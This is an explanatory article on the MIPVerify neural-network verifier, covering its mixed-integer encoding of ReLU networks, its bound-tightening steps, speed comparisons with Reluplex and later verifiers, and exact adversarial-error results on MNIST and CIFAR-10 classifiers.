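# MIPVerify's results on MNIST and CIFAR-10: exact and certified adversarial accuracy

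## What is measured and how MIPVerify computes it

MIPVerify is a program that determines whether a small change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. These networks, called image classifiers, use an image's pixel values to compute a score for each category, then choose the category with the highest score. A classifier can do well on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that a person could hardly tell apart from them. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of the mathematics behind programs of this kind, includes a photograph of a dog that the network MobileNetV2 labelled "Siberian husky" and, after a slight change to the pixels, "wallaby". Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input changed within a stated limit so that the network misclassifies it.

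Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake of MIT presented the method in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019. They applied it to networks that classify images from two standard datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories.

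Tjeng and colleagues developed MIPVerify because defences against adversarial examples had a poor record. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random point near the original image and repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the network's loss (the measure of error used in training), pulling the result back whenever it leaves the permitted range. When PGD fails, a better attack may still succeed. Researchers kept finding better attacks, and in a 2017 paper Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Matthias Hein, a mathematician at Saarland University who was not involved in the work but had tried the method, said in MIT News' *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough* (2019) that "almost all [traditional] defense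 mechanisms could be broken again". Tjeng and colleagues wanted a measure that no later attack could overturn, so for each image they needed either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

The first draft of the MIPVerify paper, in November 2017, reported solving times an order of magnitude faster than the best existing approach. By June 2018, the paper claimed a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude and reported the first exact error rate under attack for an MNIST classifier. Tjeng (2018), a master's thesis with the same title, reported the same results. The ICLR version added residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers, and increased the size of the largest network to over 100,000 ReLUs (the simple switching units described below), several orders of magnitude more than any earlier exact verifier had handled.

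### Two measures of robustness

Robustness depends on which changes to an image are allowed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation bound ε is the most that any pixel may change. All pixels may change at once, each independently, so ε limits the largest change to any single pixel, called the l∞ norm of the perturbation. At ε = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel of value 0.5 can move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A nearly black pixel of value 0.05 can move only between 0 and 0.15, because pixel values cannot be negative.

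The minimum adversarial distortion of an image is its distance to the nearest adversarial example. Finding it means minimising the distance between the original image x and an altered image x′, on the condition that x′ is a valid image and the network mislabels it. For the l∞ norm, the standard way to make this problem linear is to minimise a number ε that must be at least x′ⱼ − xⱼ and at least xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every pixel j. The larger the minimum distortion, the more robust the network is around that image.

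Adversarial error is the share of images in a test set that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change allowed at a fixed ε. Adversarial accuracy is the remaining share. A correctly classified image counts towards the adversarial error exactly when its minimum adversarial distortion is no greater than ε. Finding the adversarial error often takes less computation than finding the minimum distortions, because it requires only a yes or no for each image, not the precise distance.

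An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it unaltered or if an adversarial example is found for it. The errors found so far give a lower bound on the adversarial error. A certificate proves that no allowed change to a given image alters its correct classification. Certified images do not count as errors, so the images without a certificate give an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues stopped work on any image after 1,200 seconds, and an image that ran out of time might or might not belong in the error count.

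Suppose that, of 10,000 test images, 300 are misclassified or have a known adversarial example, 9,600 are certified robust, and the solver times out on the other 100. The adversarial error is then between 3% and 4%, and the gap is entirely due to the timeouts. With no timeouts, the error is known exactly, as it was for the MNIST network behind the paper's best-known result, at 4.38%.

An attack such as PGD can supply only the lower bound. An incomplete verifier, by contrast, is a fast program that can certify some robust inputs but leaves others undecided. It typically replaces the network with a looser description that is easier to analyse and allows every output the real network could produce, plus some it could not. If no wrong label can win under this description, the verifier certifies the image. If a wrong label can win, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never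 produce the outputs in which that label wins. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either a certificate or an adversarial example for every input. MIPVerify is complete, and much of its design aims to reduce the time it needs.

Attacks and proofs can also be used to train a network to be robust. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples with PGD and trains the network to classify them correctly. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed change to the input could cause. The bound comes from the dual of a simplified optimisation problem, a companion problem in which every solution gives an upper bound on that loss. Tjeng and colleagues examined networks trained with two kinds of dual, linear-programming (LP) and semidefinite (SDP).

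### The network as a set of constraints

Each layer of these networks computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then passes each sum through a ReLU, a unit that outputs max(x, 0). The weighted sums are linear, which makes them easy for an optimiser to handle, but the ReLUs are not linear because each one bends at zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each achievable combination of units that are on (positive input) and off (negative input). *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* points out that the number of pieces can be enormous.

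A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can describe such a function exactly. It is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU with input x and output y, MIPVerify adds a variable a that records which side of the bend the unit is on. It also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on x, with l below zero and u above it. The encoding is:

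- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≥ 0
- a is 0 or 1

When a is 0, the third and fourth constraints force y to equal 0. When a is 1, the first and second force y to equal x. In each case, the other two constraints hold automatically.

For example, if l = −1, u = 2 and x = 0.5, the correct output is 0.5. If a were 0, y would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5, which is impossible. So a must be 1, and the first two constraints then force y to be 0.5.

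A solver first drops the whole-number requirement and lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This step, called relaxation, turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. If even the relaxed problem rules out every wrong label, no adversarial example exists and the search ends. Otherwise the solver may have to pick a ReLU, split the problem into one case with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and treat each case in the same way. It can discard any case whose relaxation rules out every wrong label. At worst, the number of cases doubles with each additional ReLU, so the running time depends heavily on how early the solver can discard them.

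In the example, relaxation lets a be 0.5. The first constraint then reads y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 and the third reads y ≤ 2 × 0.5, so the output can be as high as 1.0, twice the correct value. If the only available bounds on the same input were −2 and 2, the relaxed constraints would become y ≤ 2.5 − 2a and y ≤ 2a, which meet at a = 0.625 and allow an output of 1.25. The looser lower bound alone raises the possible overestimate from 0.5 to 0.75. In general, the relaxed output can reach u(x − l)/(u − l). These errors feed into the next layer and grow there, until the relaxed network can produce almost any output and the solver has to split the problem into many cases. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, also found, when they embedded networks in larger planning problems, that the encoding's efficiency depends on how tight the bounds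 are and that tightening them can cut solution times considerably.

Even with the best possible bounds on a ReLU's input, the relaxation can allow outputs that the ReLU cannot produce. For a ReLU considered alone, with input x, the relaxation is as tight as a linear description can be. But x is itself a weighted sum of many earlier values, and *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives a small example in which a tighter relaxation exists once those values are considered. Suppose x is z₁ + z₂ − 1.5, with z₁ and z₂ each between 0 and 1. The best bounds on x are −1.5 and 0.5. At z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, x is −0.5 and the true output is zero, but the relaxed constraints allow an output of 0.25. The tightest possible relaxation would allow only zero there, since that point is a corner of the permitted square. The same paper constructs cases in which the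 excess grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledged the weakness and noted that extra constraints could reduce it. The weakness affects only speed, because the whole-number requirement still makes the final answer exact.

Similar constraints describe units that output the largest of several values, with one 0-or-1 variable per candidate and the rule that exactly one of them equals 1. Besides limits on individual pixels, the method can handle blurring or any other family of changes whose resulting images form a union of polytopes (regions with flat sides). MIPVerify uses an external optimiser to solve the problem. Tjeng and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi, and the current instructions for MIPVerify recommend either Gurobi or HiGHS.

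### Tightening the bounds before the search

Most of the method's novelty is in the steps before the solver starts. MIPVerify tries to find tight bounds l and u on the input to every ReLU and, where possible, to show that the ReLU needs no 0-or-1 variable. A ReLU is stable if its input provably keeps one sign over all allowed changes, and unstable otherwise. A stable ReLU always outputs zero if its input is never positive, and outputs its input unchanged if that input is never negative. In both cases a linear constraint can represent the ReLU, so the solver has one fewer ReLU to split into cases.

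Many units are stable because the program computes bounds separately for each test image, over only the allowed changes to that image. A pixel can range from 0 to 1 across all possible images, but around one image at ε = 0.1 it ranges over an interval of at most 0.2. The range of any weighted sum in the first layer is therefore at most a fifth as wide as it would be across all possible images. The drawback is that the bounds for one image can't be reused for another.

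The program works forward from the pixels, layer by layer, using what Tjeng and colleagues call progressive bounds tightening. For each ReLU it starts with interval arithmetic, which uses only the bounds on the previous layer and takes almost no computation. To find the highest possible value of the weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. For the lowest value it does the reverse. If the resulting interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit is stable and the program moves to the next one.

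Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are much too wide in deeper layers, because it treats the previous layer's outputs as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units both output the value of the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other and then subtracts 0.1. The true result is always −0.1. Interval arithmetic pairs the highest value of one unit with the lowest value of the other and gives a range from −0.3 to 0.1, which does not determine the sign.

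MIPVerify solves a linear program only in these undecided cases. The linear program covers all the layers up to the unit in question, relaxes the whole-number requirements, and finds the highest and lowest values that the unit's input can take under that relaxation. In the example, it accounts for the shared pixel and returns −0.1 for both, which shows that the unit is stable. If the sign is still undecided, the unit gets its 0-or-1 variable, but with tighter values of l and u than before. Solving the full MILP for each bound would give the best possible values, but the solve time can grow exponentially with depth. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound, though it may be loose.

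MIPVerify's *Core Operations* reference pages describe other ways the program reduces computation. It computes a unit's lower bound only if the upper bound is positive, because a unit whose input is never positive always outputs zero. It can also stop a calculation once the bound passes a set cutoff. If a solve reaches its time limit, the program keeps either the best bound found so far or the one from interval arithmetic, whichever is better.

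The same approach rules out labels at the end of the network. A digit classifier has ten output scores, and an adversarial example exists if any of the nine wrong ones can exceed the correct one. Suppose that, over all allowed changes to an image of a 7, the score for "7" stays between 2 and 5, the score for "1" between 1 and 4, and the score for "9" between −3 and 1.5. The score for "9" can never exceed the score for "7", so the program drops that label and stops tightening its bounds. It keeps the "1", whose score could still be the higher one. If a linear program then lowers the upper bound for "1" to 1.9, the program drops that label too. Once it has dropped every wrong label, the image is certified without any search.

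One MNIST network, trained with the LP dual for ε = 0.1, had 4,804 ReLUs. On average, only about 121 of them remained unstable per image, and the program eliminated between six and seven labels. The solver thus had about 121 on-or-off choices to consider for a typical image, instead of the 4,804 in a naive encoding. Certified training probably accounts for part of this reduction, since an adversarially trained network with the same architecture had about 546 unstable ReLUs per image.

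## Minimum distortions and speed compared with Reluplex and earlier verifiers

Fewer on-or-off choices should mean shorter running times. To measure the gain, Tjeng and colleagues first computed minimum adversarial distortions on two very small MNIST networks and compared their running times with those of Reluplex, then the leading complete verifier, which Guy Katz and colleagues had published in 2017. Like MIPVerify, Reluplex describes the network with linear constraints and splits ReLUs into on and off cases. But it uses a different kind of solver, designed for logical conditions mixed with arithmetic (satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT), and it splits a ReLU only when the search requires it. Katz and colleagues tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units and five inputs, compared with 784 inputs for an MNIST image. Checking a single data point on those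 networks could take hours.

Tjeng and colleagues reused the Reluplex results that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had obtained for both networks in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Neither network was trained for robustness, and each hidden layer has 20 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues describe the networks as having two and three hidden layers, but Weng and colleagues include the output layer in their count, which would leave one and two hidden layers. Either way, neither network has more than 60 ReLUs.

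The distortions in this experiment are targeted, meaning that the altered image must receive one particular wrong label. The ordinary minimum distortion is the smallest of the nine targeted minimums. Weng and colleagues averaged their results over 100 correctly classified test images and chose the target in three ways: the runner-up (the label with the second-highest score), a random wrong label, and the least likely label. The table gives their results for the l∞ norm.

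| Network | Target | Exact mean distortion (Reluplex) | Best certified lower bound | Bound as share of exact value | Reluplex time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Runner-up | 0.04145 | 0.0197 | 48% | 134 s |
| Smaller | Random | 0.07765 | 0.0319 | 41% | 38 s |
| Smaller | Least likely | 0.11711 | 0.0462 | 39% | 360 s |
| Larger | Runner-up | 0.04234 | 0.0171 | 40% | 4.7 h |
| Larger | Random | 0.06824 | 0.0246 | 36% | 11.6 h |
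| Larger | Least likely | 0.10449 | 0.0326 | 31% | 12.6 h |

For a random target on the smaller network, the nearest adversarial example was on average 0.078 away, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Reluplex and MIPVerify both compute exact minima, so their results for the same image should match, and only their speeds need comparing.

MIPVerify also computed exact distortions for two other distance measures, the l1 and l2 norms, for which Weng and colleagues had no exact values. The l1 norm adds up the changes to all the pixels and requires one extra variable per pixel. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, which makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic problems. For all three norms, Tjeng and colleagues found a significant gap between the exact value and the best certified bound, and the gap was larger on the deeper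 network.

### Why the certified bounds fall short

The lower bounds in the table come from an incomplete verifier that Weng and colleagues call LP-Full. It drops the whole-number requirement on every ReLU, solves linear programs at every layer, and searches for the largest ε at which it can still rule out the target label. Their own method, Fast-Lin, simplifies the network further. It encloses each unstable ReLU, with input x between l and u, between two parallel lines:

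u/(u − l) · x ≤ max(x, 0) ≤ u/(u − l) · (x − l)

In the earlier example, with l = −1, u = 2 and x = 0.5, the linear program allows any output from the true value, 0.5, up to 1.0, while Fast-Lin allows any from 0.33 to 1.0. Fast-Lin's bounds are looser, but it needs no optimiser. Linear bounds stay linear when a layer adds them up, so Fast-Lin can carry them through the whole network with matrix multiplications that take about as much computation as running the network.

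For random targets on the smaller network, Fast-Lin took 3 milliseconds per image and certified a mean distortion of 0.0309. LP-Full took several hundred times longer, 1.9 seconds, and certified 0.0319, an improvement of only 3%. The true value was more than twice as high. Most of the shortfall must come from dropping the whole-number requirement, which both methods do, and only a little from Fast-Lin's cruder linear bounds.

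As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a network that is robust at ε = 0.1 might therefore be certified only up to about 0.05. The factor of two is specific to these two networks, whose training did not take the verifier into account. Incomplete verifiers tend to give weak bounds on such networks. Weng and colleagues also applied Fast-Lin to a much wider network, with 1,024 units per layer, before and after adversarial training at ε = 0.3. For random targets, the mean bound rose from 0.022 to 0.173. Some of that rise presumably reflects greater robustness, and some may come from the bound moving closer to the true value. Separating the two would require exact minimum distortions, which Reluplex could not compute for a network of that size.

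Weng and colleagues also proved a limit on how far fast methods can close such gaps in the l1 norm. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the network can guarantee an estimate within a factor of roughly ln n of the true minimum distortion, where n is the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues had already shown that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

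The proof converts a hard problem, set cover, into a network. Set cover asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. In the simplest version of the construction, each input to the network represents one set and is 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if it is not. Each hidden unit checks whether the chosen sets contain a particular element, and the output becomes positive only if they contain all of them. The smallest change from all zeros that makes the output positive equals the size of the smallest cover. A fast and accurate estimate of the distortion would therefore give an equally good estimate for set cover, which earlier work had ruled out unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how large the gap is on trained networks.

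### How far the speed claim holds

Tjeng and colleagues claim that MIPVerify is two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex in the l∞ norm. They show MIPVerify's times only in a plot, so the exact ratios are hard to recover. If that range applied to both networks, MIPVerify would have needed 0.04 to 0.4 seconds per image for random targets on the smaller network, and 42 seconds to 7 minutes on the larger one.

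The two programs ran on different machines. Weng and colleagues timed every method on a single core of a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Tjeng and colleagues used a virtual machine with eight virtual CPUs at 2.2 GHz. Their later experiments suggest that all eight were available to one image at a time. They report a mean of 3.52 seconds per image and about 10 hours for the full test set on eight CPUs, and running the 10,000 test images one after another at that mean would take 9.8 hours.

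With perfect parallel scaling, the extra processors would make verification eight times faster, or nearly nine times with the higher clock speed. The real gain is probably smaller, because a branching search rarely divides evenly among processors and virtual CPUs often share a physical core. Dividing by eight reduces a hundredfold speedup to about twelvefold and a thousandfold one to about 125-fold, so the hardware could account for about one of the claimed orders of magnitude, but not the whole difference.

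The task also favoured MIPVerify, which can minimise the distance to an adversarial example directly. Reluplex determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so finding the minimum takes a series of runs that each halve the remaining interval. Narrowing an interval of length 1 to about 0.001 takes ten runs. Minimising directly probably reduces the work by well under a factor of ten, since runs at distances far from the true minimum tend to be easy. This advantage disappears when testing whether an image is robust at a fixed ε, so the speedup on that task may have been smaller than the headline figure.

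There is also little basis for extending the ratio to other networks. Adding one layer of 20 units multiplied Reluplex's mean time by about 126 for runner-up and least-likely targets, and by about 1,100 for random ones. On the smaller network, random targets took less time than runner-up targets, although their adversarial examples were almost twice as far from the original images. A few hard images may dominate averages like these. The experiment is good evidence that MIPVerify was at least ten times faster than Reluplex, and probably more, on networks of a few dozen ReLUs. The experiments on larger networks are stronger evidence that MIPVerify could handle them.

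### Earlier MILP verifiers

Cheng and colleagues, Lomuscio and Maganti, Dutta and colleagues, and Fischetti and Jo had already used mixed-integer programming to verify networks. None of the four groups had released their code, so Tjeng and colleagues could not time the programs directly. Instead, they removed one feature of MIPVerify at a time and measured how much slower it became. They ran this ablation at ε = 0.1 on the network with 4,804 ReLUs and LP-dual training.

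| Version of MIPVerify | Computing bounds (mean) | Main search (mean) | Total (mean) | Cases examined in search (mean) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Without the restricted input domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Without asymmetric bounds | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 4,598.15 s | 1,279.06 | 3% |

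Without progressive tightening, MIPVerify solved linear programs for every bound after the first layer, even where interval arithmetic would have determined the sign. This roughly doubled the time but did not change the search, as expected, because linear programs give bounds at least as tight as those from interval arithmetic.

Without the restricted input domain, the program computed bounds over all possible images instead of only the allowed changes to one. Computing these bounds took an initial 3,593 seconds, which the table omits, but the program could then reuse them across images, and the time spent on bounds for each image fell by more than half. However, the bounds were so loose that the search took about 700 times as long.

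Removing asymmetric bounds had by far the largest effect, raising total time about 1,300-fold to 4,598 seconds per image. At that rate, the full MNIST test set would take almost a year and a half. Three of the four earlier programs gave each ReLU a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u. An input known to lie between −1 and 2 would get the looser range −2 to 2, as in the previous section. Nearly all of the increase in time came before the main search began, probably because loose constraints in one layer produce loose bounds in the next, which leaves more units undecided and makes each linear program harder to solve.

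From these results, Tjeng and colleagues expected MIPVerify to be several orders of magnitude faster than the three programs with symmetric ranges, and at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's, which had asymmetric bounds but did not use the restricted domain. They never ran any of these programs. Their ablation measures how much each feature contributes inside MIPVerify, on one network and at one ε, and does not account for other differences between the programs. For instance, Cheng and colleagues and Fischetti and Jo computed bounds by solving the full mixed-integer problem for each unit, which takes longer than a linear program but can give tighter bounds, and no row of the table tests that trade-off. All four programs also lacked at least two of the three features, but each test removed only one, so the combined effect is unknown.

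The choice of network probably matters as well, because it had few unstable ReLUs, which suits a program that looks for stable ones. Changing the external solver on the same network raised the mean time from 3.52 seconds with Gurobi to 18.92 and 35.78 seconds with the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK, respectively. A tenfold difference between two verifiers could therefore come entirely from their solvers. The 1,300-fold effect of asymmetric bounds is too large to explain this way, and it is the most convincing part of the comparison.

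### Complete verifiers since MIPVerify

In the full program, computing bounds took 98% of the time and the search took 2%. Tjeng and colleagues suggested that methods such as Fast-Lin, which fall between interval arithmetic and linear programming in speed and tightness, could reduce the time spent on bounds. Later verifiers also used bounds of this type in the search itself.

The best known of them is α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, a 2018 method by several of the researchers behind Fast-Lin. α,β-CROWN splits ReLUs into cases as a MILP solver does, but instead of solving a linear program for each case, it passes linear bounds through the network on a GPU. The α refers to tuning those bounds by gradient ascent, and the β to a way of including the on-or-off choices already made. A single pass may certify less than half of the true distortion, as in the 2018 experiment, but each pass takes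 so little computation that the program can make a great many splits.

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every program on rented machines of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN came first that year, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. In both years the best programs combined GPU bound propagation with splitting.

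MIPVerify did not compete in 2026, and the scoring gives no bonus for speed within the time limit, so the results can't be used to calculate how its speed compares with that of the newer programs. They do allow a rough comparison with Reluplex, because one set of problems consists of 186 checks on the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex work. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three programs, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. GPUs don't fully explain the improvement, since nnenum solved 98% of the checks on a machine without one.

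On the same problems, splitting ReLUs still adds a lot to a good incomplete method. SuperSimple, an entry its developer intended as a baseline, searches for counterexamples with PGD and then tries to prove the property with α-CROWN bounds, but never splits a ReLU. It proved 54 of the properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

Some verifiers still use mixed-integer programming for small networks. For these, α,β-CROWN can switch to Tjeng and colleagues' formulation, using bounds from α-CROWN instead of MIPVerify's own tightening steps. Vibecheck also includes a mixed-integer linear programming solver.

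Even the leading program, α,β-CROWN, leaves some images undecided. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with a recent certified-training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Across all six, 5% of the images timed out. Among the four CIFAR-10 networks, the rate was about 1.3% for both networks at ε = 8/255, but at ε = 2/255 it was 6.6% for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. The 1,433 timeouts on that wider network would take more than 16 days if run one after another. Kaulen regards complete verification as an increasingly serious bottleneck for research on certified training, because a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

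## Bounds on adversarial error for eleven MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers

For their main results, Tjeng and colleagues bounded the adversarial error of eleven classifiers, nine for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, each over the full test set of 10,000 images. All eleven were trained to be robust and were larger than the earlier networks, which had a few dozen ReLUs.

The small convolutional network has two layers that pass small filters over the image, then a fully connected layer of 100 units, each of which receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It has 4,804 ReLUs in its MNIST version and 6,244 in its CIFAR-10 version. The large convolutional network has four filter layers and 48,064 ReLUs. Of the two fully connected networks tested, one has 400 ReLUs in two layers and the other has 500 in a single layer. The residual network is the largest, with 107,496 ReLUs.

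ε is much smaller for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, at 2/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range, because CIFAR-10's categories lie closer together. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour in another category is about 0.212 in CIFAR-10 and 0.737 in MNIST.

| Dataset | Network | Training | ε | Test error | Lower bound | Upper bound | Earlier upper bound |
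|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Large convolutional | LP dual | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 4.45% |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | LP dual | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.21% | 7.21% | none |
| MNIST | Fully connected, 400 ReLUs | Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| MNIST | Fully connected, 500 ReLUs | SDP dual | 0.1 | 4.18% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 34.77% |
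| MNIST | Small convolutional | LP dual | 0.2 | 4.23% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | LP dual | 0.3 | 11.16% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 41.98% |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | LP dual | 0.3 | 11.40% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | LP dual | 0.4 | 26.13% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | LP dual | 2/255 | 39.14% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 53.59% |
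| CIFAR-10 | Residual | LP dual | 8/255 | 72.93% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 78.52% |

Test error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. Each image counts for 0.01 percentage points, and the gap between the two bounds is the share of images on which verification timed out. The earlier upper bounds came from incomplete verifiers. MIPVerify lowered all ten, even those for the LP- and SDP-trained networks, which had been trained to directly minimise the quantity used to compute the earlier bound.

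### The exact results

The two bounds coincide for five of the eleven networks. The best known of these is the small LP-trained network at ε = 0.1, with an adversarial error of exactly 4.38%. The network misclassifies 189 unperturbed test images. MIPVerify found adversarial examples for another 249 and certified the remaining 9,562. Previously, the error was known only to lie between 4.11%, the share of errors PGD had found, and 5.82%. For more than 95% of the images, the solver finished without splitting any ReLUs.

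The other three exact results for this design come from separate networks trained for ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The earlier bounds were higher than the exact error by 1.4 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 6.8 at 0.2, 9.2 at 0.3 and 13.5 at 0.4.

Errors of this size can reverse a comparison between networks. At ε = 0.3, the earlier upper bounds on adversarial error were 41.98% for the large convolutional network and 35.03% for the small one, which made the small one look more robust. The large network is actually more robust, with an adversarial error of at most 24.19%, compared with exactly 25.79% for the small one. The earlier verifier's bound was much looser for the large network.

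These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found that a complete verifier that ignored rounding error produced false certificates of robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested could guarantee how a network behaves when run on a computer.

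### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training provides no certificates, so a complete verifier is most useful for networks trained this way. For the fully connected network, MIPVerify replaced an upper bound of 15.41% with an exact error of 9.74%. This network had an advantage because it was trained on adversarial examples at ε = 0.15, and Tjeng and colleagues tested it at the smaller ε = 0.1.

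The adversarially trained convolutional network was harder to verify. MIPVerify counted 421 errors and ran out of time on 300 images, so the network's adversarial error is between 4.21% and 7.21%. The LP-trained network with the same architecture has about twice the test error (1.89% against 0.96%), but it is unclear which is more robust. The adversarially trained network is more robust only if fewer than 17 of its 300 undecided images have an adversarial example.

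Neither network is typical of adversarial training, because both also had l1 regularisation, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and so drives many weights to zero or close to it. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by two of MIPVerify's developers, gives an idea of how much this helps the verifier. It reports results for small convolutional MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.1. With adversarial training alone, MIPVerify certified only 19 of the first 100 test images, with an hour for each. With l1 regularisation, it certified 82% of the full test set, with a limit of two minutes per image. Setting all weights below 0.001 to zero raised this to 89%. The two changes together reduced test accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points.

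On larger networks, l1 regularisation is not enough to make verification practical. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) applied a more recent complete verifier to seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained with adversarial training and l1 regularisation. At ε = 2/255, AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, failed on 73% of the test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500, given up to ten minutes per image. At 8/255, the attacks failed on 42%, and the verifier certified none. The exact figure of 9.74% is therefore weak evidence that a complete verifier can handle adversarially trained networks in general.

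### The SDP-trained network

MIPVerify's weakest result was on the SDP-trained network, which has only 500 ReLUs. It timed out on 1,645 images, so the network's adversarial error is known only to be between 14.36% and 30.81%. The incomplete SDP verifier, developed alongside the training method, certified 372 of those images, and counting them would lower the upper bound to 27.09%. MIPVerify certified 768 images that the SDP verifier could not, so it still certified more in total, as it did on every other network with an earlier bound.

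The likely reason is a mismatch between the training method and the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports that an LP-based incomplete verifier certified 88% of images for an LP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, but only 42% for an SDP-trained one. MIPVerify's bounds also come from linear programs, and on the SDP-trained network they did not rule out any wrong labels before the search began.

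Tjeng and colleagues also noticed that many of this network's weights were close to zero. Setting the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero reduced the share of images that timed out from 16.45% to 3.23% and lowered the upper bound on adversarial error to 18.26%. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

### Why size is a poor guide to verification time

The table below compares six of the networks, in order of how many ReLUs remained unstable for an average image.

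| Network | Training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Labels ruled out before search (mean) | Time per image (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP dual | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | SDP dual | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | LP dual | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 s |
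| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | LP dual | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 15.23 s |

The SDP-trained network was the slowest to verify, though it is one of the smallest. The residual network has 215 times as many ReLUs but took about a twentieth of the time per image, because fewer than 2% of its ReLUs were unstable. The two small convolutional MNIST networks differ only in training, yet one took almost 39 times as long to verify as the other.

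Tjeng and colleagues concluded that verification time depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of wrong labels not yet ruled out. Neither count is sufficient alone. The residual network has more unstable ReLUs than any other network in the table, yet it took far less time than the adversarially trained convolutional network. This may be partly because it misclassifies 73% of the images before any alteration, and those need no search. But even if all the time went on the other 27%, they would average only about 56 seconds each. For 95% of images on the residual network, the solver examined at most three cases, compared with up to 3,529 on the adversarially trained one. LP training probably accounts for much of this difference, because it trains a network to have tight linear bounds, which let the solver rule out wrong labels while many ReLUs are still undecided.

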